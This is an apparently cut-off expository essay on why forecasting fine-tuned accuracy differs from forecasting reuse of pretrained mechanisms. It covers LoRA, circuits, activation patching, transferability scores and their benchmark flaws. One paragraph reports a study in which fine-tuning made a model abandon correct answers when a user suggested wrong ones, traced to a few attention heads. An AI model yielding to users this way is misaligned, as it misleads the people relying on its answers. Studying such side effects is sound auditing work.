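# Why predicting fine-tuned accuracy differs from predicting reuse of pretrained mechanisms

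## Fine-tuning, circuits and the two things a forecast can be about

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained on something broader. It is the usual way to turn a general model into one that sorts medical reports or answers customers' questions. A developer may have many pretrained models to choose from and too little money to fine-tune them all, so researchers look for ways to forecast the result beforehand. Most of them forecast the accuracy the model will reach. One can also ask whether that accuracy will come from mechanisms the model learned in its earlier training or from new ones built during fine-tuning. People often answer this second question with evidence about the first.

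### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as a large collection of radiological images. The *target task* is the task the model is fine-tuned to do. *Fine-tuned accuracy* is the share of held-out examples of that task, meaning examples not used in training, that the fine-tuned model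 gets right.

Common ways to fine-tune a network differ in how much of it they change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while linear probing freezes the whole network and trains only a new output layer on top of it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on test examples similar to the training data, because it can adapt the network's internal features to the task. It also found that full fine-tuning can do worse on examples that differ a great deal from the training data, because it distorts those features.

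The third way adds small matrices and trains only those. The best-known version comes from *LoRA* (2021), whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer of the pretrained model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, the fine-tuned layer multiplies it by

W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here W₀ stays frozen and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B is m by r and A is r by n, with r small. Training therefore adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

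It is tempting to read the answer to the second question off the method. With linear probing the inference is sound, since everything below the output layer is pretraining's work by construction. It fails for LoRA. The old weights are still there, but the added matrices can redirect what they compute. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found that LoRA often introduces strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to directions that already existed. So the method that freezes the old weights can leave the more foreign structure behind. (This is a fact about weights. What the network computes with them is a further question.)

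In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples of the task into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *Few-shot performance* is the model's accuracy when prompted this way.

### Circuits, and how to test a component

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. The additions come from two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between places in the text. It scores the tokens up to the current one and copies over a mixture of their information, weighted towards the tokens with high scores. Each layer has a dozen or more heads working in parallel, and different heads learn to copy different information. An MLP layer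 works on each token's list separately, transforming the information already there and often supplying stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that this design suits such research because the components only add to a shared total, so researchers can single out what each one contributed.

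A *mechanism* is the computation inside a model that produces a behaviour. A *circuit* is a description of one: a set of components and connections, found by an explicit method, that accounts for most of the behaviour. (Circuits are not unique; Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two standard search methods on the same tasks, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

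A well-studied case is how a model finishes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the name movers, copies the other name to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the prediction.

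The blunter way to test whether a head matters is ablation, which means switching the head off and checking whether the model does worse at the behaviour. The simplest method is to set the head's output to zero, but later components may rely on its average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs here but not which name it is. If the model then stops preferring "Mary", that preference depended on something the head supplied.

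Activation patching is more precise. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and patching moves an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the Mary sentence goes like this:

1. Write a second sentence that differs only in the respect under study: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
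2. Run the model on the second sentence and save the output of the head in question.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
4. See how far the prediction moves from "Mary" towards "John".

A large shift means the head carries information about who gave and who received. No shift means the model can keep its answer for this pair of sentences without that head's original output. The test does not pick up heads that deal with what the two sentences share, such as the grammar and the shop.

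The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Moving an activation from the altered sentence into the original tests whether the component is *necessary* for the original answer. Moving one from the original into the altered sentence tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can do a job alone, knocking out one changes nothing, even if that head was doing the job. An ablation that does no damage is therefore weak evidence that a component was doing nothing. Wang and colleagues found a version of this problem in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so.

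### Two forecasts, and two invented models

Before fine-tuning starts, a forecaster can try to predict two different facts about the resulting model. One is its fine-tuned accuracy. The other is *reuse*, the degree to which that accuracy will depend causally on a mechanism built in pretraining. Measuring accuracy takes held-out examples and an answer key. Measuring reuse takes experiments of the kind just described, on the fine-tuned model and usually on the pretrained one as well. Reuse is an example of a *mechanistic outcome*, a measured fact about which mechanism a fine-tuned model uses. An *accuracy predictor* is any quantity computed before fine-tuning to forecast fine-tuned accuracy. Attempts to forecast reuse are rarer, though *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict a fine-tuned model's circuits from its pretrained weights.

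Suppose we fine-tune two pretrained models, A and B, on the same task. Each model reads a short story in which one person hands something to another, and must name the receiver. When tested on 1,000 new stories, each model gets 920 right, so both have a fine-tuned accuracy of 92%.

In model A, pretraining built a circuit much like the one in GPT-2 small, and fine-tuning strengthened it, so the same heads do the same jobs more reliably. Ablating that circuit reduces A to guessing. In model B, fine-tuning built a new computation out of other heads and MLP layers. B still scores about 92% when whatever pretraining built for this kind of sentence is ablated, assuming the experimenter has ruled out backups of the kind found in GPT-2 small. An accuracy predictor that gave 92% for both models would be correct, but its predictions wouldn't show which model relies on its pretrained circuit.

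The best real example of A also has a little of B in it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found a circuit of 72 heads, then looked for it in two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Those versions answered 82% of the box questions correctly, against 66% for the original. When they ablated every head outside this circuit, the fine-tuned versions still reached 72% or 73%, so most of the performance, but not all of it, survived on inherited heads. A new search in the fine-tuned models found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

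A clean example of B is harder to find. *TuCo* (2025), which proposes a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response, starts from an idealised picture in which fine-tuning creates new circuits and their outputs are added to those of the pretrained ones. The new circuits are B's new computation, but the pretrained circuits still run alongside them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared language models that write from left to right with versions of them further trained to fill in masked words in any order. It kept the 1,000 most influential connections in each model. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Qwen2.5-7B and its further-trained version shared roughly 320 of the 1,000. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead, they shared about 16. The small overlap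 on the puzzle suggests B, but the models aren't a matched pair, because the further-trained version was twice as accurate on it (48% against 24%). The 1,000 connections are also a summary of each model's computation rather than a complete circuit.

The second forecast matters to anyone who cares what fine-tuning will preserve, overwrite or leave fragile. A developer who teaches a model to refuse one kind of request wants to know whether it will start refusing others. In the small models of *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), such spillover was associated with two tasks sharing circuitry. Developers may also want an adapted model to keep its older abilities. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained one language model to equivalent accuracy on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, it lost more of its pretrained language ability with full fine-tuning.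 Auditors need the second forecast too, because a forecast of accuracy on the training task would not reveal side effects like the one Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the model then began to drop correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one, about as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads undid more than half of these switches, and further tests indicated that such heads already exist in base models.

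In a model of any size, a large benefit from pretraining does not by itself show that the model is reusing pretrained mechanisms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a small experiment in which networks that had learned addition went on to learn subtraction, which can use the same internal ingredients. Training from scratch took 1,410 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 640 for a network whose addition circuit was concentrated in few neurons and 1,540 for one whose circuit was spread over many. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, so pretraining had helped partly by leaving neurons free for the new task, not by supplying a mechanism. These are tiny networks on a toy problem, and large language models may behave differently.

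Testing a predictor against fine-tuned accuracy can show that it forecasts fine-tuned accuracy. The test is evidence about reuse of pretrained mechanisms only to the extent that accuracy and reuse are correlated across the models being compared. That correlation may hold for some tasks and not others, and checking it requires measuring which mechanisms the fine-tuned models use.

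## Transferability scores and the accuracy they are tested against

Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, hosts more than 15,000 pretrained models for classifying images, according to Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) in *Occam's model*, too many to fine-tune them all and see which does best. Fine-tuning one image network on one dataset, with a proper search over training settings, took You, Liu and colleagues (2021) about 45 hours in *LogME*. A developer can instead compute a *transferability score*, which uses a pretrained model's outputs or features on the target data to predict its accuracy after fine-tuning. Features are the numbers a network computes just before its output layer. You and colleagues computed their score in 50 seconds, including 37 seconds to run the images through the network.

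A transferability score needs only to rank the models correctly by fine-tuned accuracy, not to resemble an accuracy itself, so that the developer can fine-tune just the top one or few. Few-shot performance is another predictor of accuracy, obtained by prompting a language model.

### What the scores measure

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) proposed *LEEP* (Log Expected Empirical Prediction), a score for models already trained to classify. It measures how well the model's old labels predict the new ones, based on which new label each old one tends to go with.

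Let x_i be the i-th of n target examples and y_i its target label. Let θ(x_i)_z be the probability the pretrained model gives to its old label z on that example. The translation from old labels to new ones is

P(y | z) = Σ_{i: y_i = y} θ(x_i)_z / Σ_i θ(x_i)_z

and the score is

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_z P(y_i | z) · θ(x_i)_z )

Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from trucks, and the target task is to tell foxes from buses. We run eight labelled photographs through the network. The first four columns below are the data, and the last two are what LEEP computes from them.

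| Photo | Target label | Model's "cat" | Model's "truck" | Probability of the right label | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 2 | fox | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| 3 | fox | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| 4 | fox | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| 5 | bus | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 6 | bus | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 7 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
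| 8 | bus | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.58 |

The "cat" column adds up to 4.0, and foxes account for 3.2 of it, so P(fox | cat) = 0.8 and P(bus | cat) = 0.2. The "truck" column also adds up to 4.0, with 0.8 from foxes, so P(fox | truck) = 0.2 and P(bus | truck) = 0.8. For photo 4, the probability of "fox" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The LEEP score is the average of the last column, −0.39. The best possible score is 0, and a model that gave the same outputs for foxes and buses would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

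If we swap the two output columns, so that the model labels foxes as trucks and buses as cats, the score stays at −0.39. This is sensible for ranking models, because a new output layer can easily relabel the classes. But the score depends only on the table, and the same table could come from a network that detects fur or from one that detects grass in the background.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that LEEP can't exceed the average log-probability that the best retrained output layer would give the correct labels when the rest of the network is frozen. The proof assumes that the candidate output layers include LEEP's own translation. This bound ties LEEP more closely to linear probing than to full fine-tuning.

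Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PACTran*, point out that LEEP builds the translation and evaluates it on the same examples, so it behaves more like training error than like error on new data. LEEP also depends on the old labels. In tests by You and colleagues, it ranked models in roughly the wrong order on a dataset of textures, whose classes have little to do with the objects the models were trained to recognize. A variant called N-LEEP avoids the old labels by clustering the target examples by their features and using the clusters instead.

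LogME, the score of You and colleagues, works on the features directly. Imagine putting a linear output layer with weights w on top of the frozen network. One could find the best w and see how well it fits, but with many features and few examples almost any labels can be fitted. LogME instead averages over all possible values of w:

LogME = max_{α, β} (1/n) log ∫ p(w | α) p(y | F, w, β) dw

Here F holds the features of the n examples and y holds their labels, written as numbers. The constant α sets how strongly the layer's weights w should stay near zero, and β sets how closely the labels should follow the layer's output. The score is high when a broad range of plausible output layers would make the observed labels likely, and low when only a few finely tuned values of w would. With several classes, LogME scores each class as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the results.

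An older measure, the H-score, compares how far apart the classes lie with how much the features vary overall. It equals tr(Σ_f⁻¹ Σ_z), where Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the features, Σ_z is the covariance matrix after replacing each example's features with its class average, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is large when the class averages differ a lot and the features don't duplicate one another. For some years, papers used it as a baseline for newer scores. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, traced much of its poor performance to bad estimates of the two matrices. On synthetic data with too few examples, the H-score was about 75 times too large. A standard statistical correction made it competitive with LogME.

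The simplest score of the lot comes from Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*. They split the target training set into 80% and 20%. For each example in the smaller part S₂, they find the 200 examples in the larger part with the most similar features (by the angle between the two lists of numbers) and let those neighbours vote on its label. The score is the share of correct votes:

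k-NN score = (1/|S₂|) Σ_{x in S₂} [vote(x) = label(x)]

where the bracket is 1 if the vote is right and 0 otherwise. Across more than 42,000 experiments, this was the only one of 24 methods whose correlation with the results of fine-tuning stayed positive in every setting. (The settings included predicting the gain from pretraining as well as final accuracy.)

All four scores describe the pretrained network before fine-tuning changes it. You et al. acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave the changes during fine-tuning to future work. Ding et al. also hold the feature network fixed when they derive their own score, to save computation. A high score therefore means that the pretrained features already partly separate the target classes, but it does not show whether the fine-tuned model will keep using those features.

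### The standard test

Researchers test a transferability score by fine-tuning all the models after all, once, and checking whether the score would have ranked them correctly. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, describe the usual procedure for image models (SITE stands for source independent transferability estimation, meaning that the score doesn't need the pretraining data):

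1. Take a pool of pretrained models. The usual pool has 11 networks: four ResNets, three DenseNets, and one each of Inception-v3, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and MNASNet.
2. Fine-tune each one on the target dataset with every combination of four learning rates and five weight decays. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Keep the combination that does best on a validation set.
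3. Fine-tune the model with those settings and measure its accuracy on the test set. This accuracy, G, counts as the truth.
4. Compute the transferability score, T, from the pretrained model and the target data.
5. Measure how well the ordering by T agrees with the ordering by G, and repeat for each target dataset.

The measure of agreement is a version of Kendall's tau. For M models, the plain version goes through every pair and adds 1 if the scores and the accuracies order the pair the same way, and −1 if they order it oppositely:

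τ = 2/(M(M − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} sgn(G_i − G_j) · sgn(T_i − T_j)

The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Kendall's τ is 1 when the scores and accuracies rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed, and it averages 0 for random scores. You et al. note that if one model scores higher than another, it has a (τ + 1)/2 chance of also being more accurate, so a τ of 0.5 means a 75% chance.

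Developers care more about the top of the list than the bottom, so most papers use *weighted Kendall's tau*:

τ_w = Σ_{i<j} w_ij · sgn(G_i − G_j) · sgn(T_i − T_j) / Σ_{i<j} w_ij, with w_ij = 1/r_i + 1/r_j

where r_i is the model's rank by accuracy, counting from 1. Take four models. If a score gets everything right except that it swaps the best two, plain tau is 0.67 and weighted tau is 0.52. If it swaps the worst two instead, plain tau is still 0.67 but weighted tau is 0.81. (The 75% reading is only a rough guide for the weighted version, though You and colleagues use it there as well.)

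The test compares fine-tuned models only by the order of their accuracies, without examining their internals. Models A and B from the previous section both reach 92%, though by different mechanisms, so they would be tied. The term sgn(G_A − G_B) would then be zero, and their pair would add nothing to tau whatever their scores. Even a score that reliably distinguished A from B would not raise tau by doing so.

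### A fixed ranking that beats the scores

The standard procedure is seriously flawed even as a test of accuracy prediction, as Singh and colleagues showed in October 2025. Most of the 11 models belong to two families, and within a family the bigger network usually ranks higher. ResNet-152, the largest ResNet in the pool, came first on 8 of the 10 datasets whose rankings Singh and colleagues plotted. Second place always went to ResNet-152, ResNet-101 or DenseNet-201. MobileNet and MNASNet, designed for phones and similar devices, consistently came last.

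So they tried a ranking that uses no target data at all. It runs ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. In other words, it alternates between the two big families, from large to small, and puts everything else at the end. They used this same list for every dataset and compared it with six published scores. These are the weighted taus for the list and the best three:

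| Target dataset | Fixed ranking | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (common objects) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (common objects) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

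The fixed ranking averages 0.91, while LogME, the best of the published scores, averages 0.57. Only the H-score ever matches the fixed ranking, and only on CIFAR-10.

A single list can do this well on six datasets only if the correct ranking hardly changes from one dataset to the next, so a score can do well on the benchmark by detecting which networks are big. That is a flaw in the benchmark even if the list isn't an honest forecast. Singh and colleagues designed the list to exploit the benchmark's known bias, and a developer with a new pool of models wouldn't have it.

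They also tested the scores without this help by removing ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 one after another, which left seven models, including the two smaller ResNets and one DenseNet. Most scores dropped sharply, and all of them ended below 0.6 on every dataset except DTD and Pets. Each score also fell steeply on at least one dataset when a single model was removed.

The sizes of the score gaps were nearly as unhelpful. On the pets dataset, a difference of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5% or of 0.5%, so a developer would learn little from it about whether a larger model is worth its running costs.

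The language-model results of You and colleagues have the same weakness. They reported a perfect weighted tau of 1 on three tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In the numbers Singh and colleagues reprint, each of those tasks had only four models, and RoBERTa ranked first on all three.

The fixed ranking also matters for studying reuse, because whether a model reuses a pretrained mechanism depends on both the model and the task. Pretraining may have built something useful for following who gave what to whom but nothing useful for arithmetic puzzles. The left-to-right and masked language models in the previous section, for instance, shared far more connections on one task than on another. A ranking that is identical for every task can't represent such differences. Yet such a ranking gets a nearly perfect result on the standard benchmark, so a high benchmark result can't be evidence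 that a transferability score captures anything about the fit between model and task.

The list might still be right about reuse on average, perhaps because bigger networks contain more mechanisms and so reuse more of them on most tasks. The benchmark has no data on this. Even if it were true, the list would not identify the exceptions, which are the tasks a developer would want to know about. Unlike the list, LogME and the other scores change with the target data. But the benchmark can't show whether those changes track anything beyond accuracy, and on most of these datasets they don't track accuracy especially well.

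### The 2022 stability study and later benchmarks

Three years earlier, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) had investigated why papers kept contradicting each other about which transferability score was best. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, they built 715,000 variations of the standard test by changing the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of agreement. Most of the variations reuse the same fine-tuned models in different combinations, so they required far less training than 715,000 separate experiments would.

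To measure stability, they took pairs of experiments that differed in just one respect, ranked the competing scores by how well they did in each, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. A tau of 1 would mean that the change left the ranking the same. When they changed only the target dataset, tau averaged 0.62 for choosing among network designs in image classification and 0.23 for choosing among pretraining datasets in image segmentation (labelling every pixel). Changing only the pool of models affected the rankings less, with averages of 0.80 for classification and 0.60 for segmentation. N-LEEP was the best score in 73% of the classification experiments but only 4% of the segmentation experiments, where LogME was best in 56%.

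They also tested a design that keeps one pretrained model and varies the task. From a large dataset they drew 100 smaller ones, with 2% to 100% of the classes, and checked whether each score could predict which would be easiest. The number of classes alone, used as a baseline, averaged a weighted tau of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for LEEP, 0.90 for the best score and −0.78 for LogME. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP fell to 0.42 and LogME rose to 0.46.

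Some of LEEP's original success probably came from counting classes, since Nguyen and colleagues had tested it on 200 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100 with between 2 and 100 classes each. Ibrahim and colleagues had noticed the same bias and suggested comparing scores with a relative measure of accuracy in such cases. The class count, which depends only on the task, and the fixed ranking, which depends only on the model, each do well on a common test without containing any information about how the model and the task fit together.

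Later benchmarks fixed some of these problems. Sorkhei and colleagues varied the kind of image, the task and the network design separately. Their 11 designs included several transformers and mostly avoided small and large versions of the same network. When only the design varied, the k-NN score's weighted tau averaged about 0.60 over 12 datasets, which is decent evidence that a score can forecast accuracy even when the networks have no obvious order of size. None of the 24 methods they compared was a fixed ranking of the networks, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.60 a good fixed ranking would have matched. In *Occam's model*, Singh and colleagues used newer transformer-based networks and datasets from seven domains, including flowers, plant diseases and satellite images.

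Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) compared seven scores on eight datasets in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*. On every dataset, the scores' rankings of the models agreed poorly with the rankings by fine-tuned accuracy. When they computed LogME on small random samples of a breast ultrasound dataset, a model pretrained on blood cells ranked best on some samples and worst on another.

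The model ranking treated as ground truth also depended on the metric. A model pretrained on colon tissue tied for second among 12 by accuracy on the ultrasound images, but came eleventh by AUROC, which is less sensitive to uneven class sizes. The test set has only 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.64 percentage points, and several models tied. The differences between models are small enough that part of what a score has to predict is noise.

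The largest of the new medical benchmarks, *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026), covers 23 candidate models and 14 tasks. Its model rankings are less consistent across tasks than the old benchmark's, and no model ranked in the top three on every task, so a fixed list should do worse there. The paper's own score, InsightRank, kept strong models on its three-model shortlists for segmentation. For classification and regression, it ranked models better on average than comparable older scores, but its shortlists missed the winners. These changes improve how researchers test accuracy forecasts, but the outcome they measure is still the fine-tuned model's performance.

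One recent measure does involve a change inside the network, and it is easy to mistake for evidence about mechanisms. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, let the pretrained model label the target images itself, train it on those labels for two passes through the data, and measure how far its weights have moved. The score is

T = −W(θ, θ′)

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of values into the other. A smaller shift gives a higher score. Since this compares weights before and after a round of fine-tuning, it isn't a forecast in the sense used here, although the round is short (about five to seven minutes when they trained the whole network).

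Kazemi and colleagues tried the weight distance because existing scores did much worse on models pretrained on something other than ImageNet, the photo collection behind most earlier tests. The average weighted tau of one such score, ETran, fell from 0.56 to 0.14 when the models were pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead. The weight distance's average fell less, from 0.46 to 0.33.

The formula has two problems as a guide to reuse. Taken literally, it compares the overall spread of weight values, so a network with all its weights shuffled into different places would count as not having moved. It also doesn't use the target labels, so a model would get the same score for sorting a set of photographs by species as for sorting them by time of day, even if it had a ready-made mechanism for only one of those tasks.

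## Few-shot performance and perplexity as predictors for language models

A developer can compare language models by testing their few-shot performance, which requires no training and seems to be better evidence about mechanisms than a transferability score. If a model with fixed weights gets 60% of a set of questions right after seeing five solved ones, some mechanism inside it must already produce those answers. It is natural to expect fine-tuning to reuse and improve that mechanism.

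This expectation bundles together three claims:

1. The pretrained model already has a mechanism for the task.
2. Fine-tuning keeps that mechanism.
3. The kept mechanism produces the fine-tuned accuracy.

In the invented model B, the first two could be true and the third false.

If all three claims held, and models differed mainly in how good their mechanism was, then the model with better few-shot performance on a task should usually have better fine-tuned accuracy. Researchers can test this prediction without examining the models' internals.

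### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, continued the pretraining of a language model with one billion weights in 50 different ways, on up to 100 billion tokens each. They varied the training objective, the learning rate and the mix of web pages, code, books and other text. Because every version has the same size, a ranking by size, which worked so well on the image benchmark, can't distinguish between them.

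They then fine-tuned each version on commonsense reasoning and two kinds of question answering. In closed-book question answering, the model answers trivia questions from memory. In the other kind, a search system supplies a document with each question to help the model answer.

One of their predictors was perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, t_1 to t_N, it is

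PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Zeng and colleagues also tried a gap-filling version of perplexity, which hides about 15% of the text in runs of about three tokens and measures how well the model restores them. The other predictors were few-shot performance on each of the three tasks.

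Fifty models make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the test is whether the model with the better predictor value also does better after fine-tuning. A coin toss would be right half the time. (Ignoring ties, this share is the (τ + 1)/2 of the previous section, so 0.70 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.40.)

| Predictor | Fine-tuned commonsense | Fine-tuned, with retrieved text | Fine-tuned closed-book |
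|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.354 |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 0.703 | 0.622 | 0.609 |
| Few-shot commonsense | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.525 |
| Few-shot with retrieved text | 0.696 | 0.766 | 0.704 |
| Few-shot closed-book | 0.437 | 0.447 | 0.467 |

Ordinary perplexity does worse than chance on all three tasks. It still carries some information, since always choosing the model with the worse perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. Much of this comes from the choice of models. Those trained to fill gaps in text tend to be poor at predicting the next token but good after fine-tuning. One of them had the worst ordinary perplexity of all 50 models and one of the best fine-tuned commonsense scores. The relationship might well be different among models trained only to predict the next token.

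Few-shot closed-book performance is the most relevant predictor for reuse, because it uses the same datasets as the fine-tuning and the model must answer from memory in both cases. It should measure the task's own mechanism if any predictor does, yet it identifies the better model only 46.7% of the time. Few-shot performance with retrieved text, where the model can read the answer in the text, does so 70.4% of the time.

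### Why the best predictor isn't a sign of reuse

A predictor can succeed because it measures the mechanism that fine-tuning will use, or because something else affects both the predictor and the fine-tuned accuracy. The learning rate in continued pretraining seems to be such a common cause. The five models below had the same data and objective, a mixture of next-token prediction and gap-filling, and differed only in learning rate. The perplexity column gives 1/PPL, as Zeng and colleagues do, so higher is better for every measure.

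| Learning rate | 1/PPL | Few-shot closed-book | Few-shot with retrieved text | Fine-tuned closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.395 | 20.4 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| 0.00025 | 0.392 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.388 | 19.9 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
| 0.00075 | 0.385 | 19.3 | 42.8 | 38.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.382 | 19.5 | 43.3 | 38.9 |

As the learning rate goes up, the fine-tuned score rises steadily and few-shot closed-book performance drifts down. Of the ten pairs in this group, perplexity orders none correctly, few-shot closed-book performance orders one, and few-shot performance with retrieved text orders eight. This is an unusually tidy group, and others are messier. (The few-shot question-answering scores at the two highest learning rates also have an extra decimal place in the published data. They may come from a separate evaluation run, which could account for some of the jump from 36.5 to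 42.8.)

Zeng and colleagues found another sign that the predictors reflect general properties of the models. They trained a classifier to combine all five predictors and choose the better model of a pair. Trained and tested on closed-book question answering, the classifier was right 75.3% of the time. It was still right on 70.7% of closed-book pairs when trained on commonsense reasoning instead. Since it transfers this well between tasks, the classifier probably doesn't rely much on each task's particular mechanism.

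Two things limit what we can conclude from the gap between 0.467 and 0.704. First, the tasks overlap, because both closed-book datasets are also among the four used with retrieved text. The retrieved document is sometimes irrelevant, and the model may then answer from memory, so few-shot performance with retrieved text could partly measure recall. Second, 48 of the 50 models have few-shot closed-book scores in a narrow range, from 15.9 to 21.7, so fairly small measurement errors could scramble their order.

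A failed prediction also does not show that the mechanism went unused. All 50 models derive from one base model and probably share most of what it learned. They could all reuse the same recall mechanism to the same degree and differ in fine-tuned accuracy for other reasons. Comparing them would then not reveal the mechanism's effect, because its reuse would not vary between models.

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) studies models pretrained on nine data mixtures and compares their accuracy on 20 benchmarks before and after general instruction training. For models with a billion parameters, the average correlation between the two was about 0.6, but it was weaker on tasks that depend on fine distinctions in meaning. Fan and colleagues suggest that on those tasks fine-tuning reorganises how the model works instead of building on what it learned in pretraining. However,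 their evidence consists of accuracies and confidence levels, which don't measure mechanisms directly. With nine data points, a single correlation must also exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studied models pretrained on data that stays with many separate owners. The models differed substantially in perplexity, but the differences mostly vanished after full fine-tuning on GLUE. According to the paper, fine-tuning can "overwrite or compensate for" differences from pretraining. Overwriting removes the old mechanism, while compensating may leave it running, but the scores are the same either way.

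### What few-shot success shows about the pretrained model

The claim that the model already has a mechanism is the safest of the three, because prompting changes no weights. But a few-shot prompt requires the model to work out the task from the examples and then do it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the attention heads responsible for few-shot performance in 12 language models with up to seven billion weights. They compared induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task, shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and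 patched the average back in. A head counts as a function-vector head if this restores the right answer.

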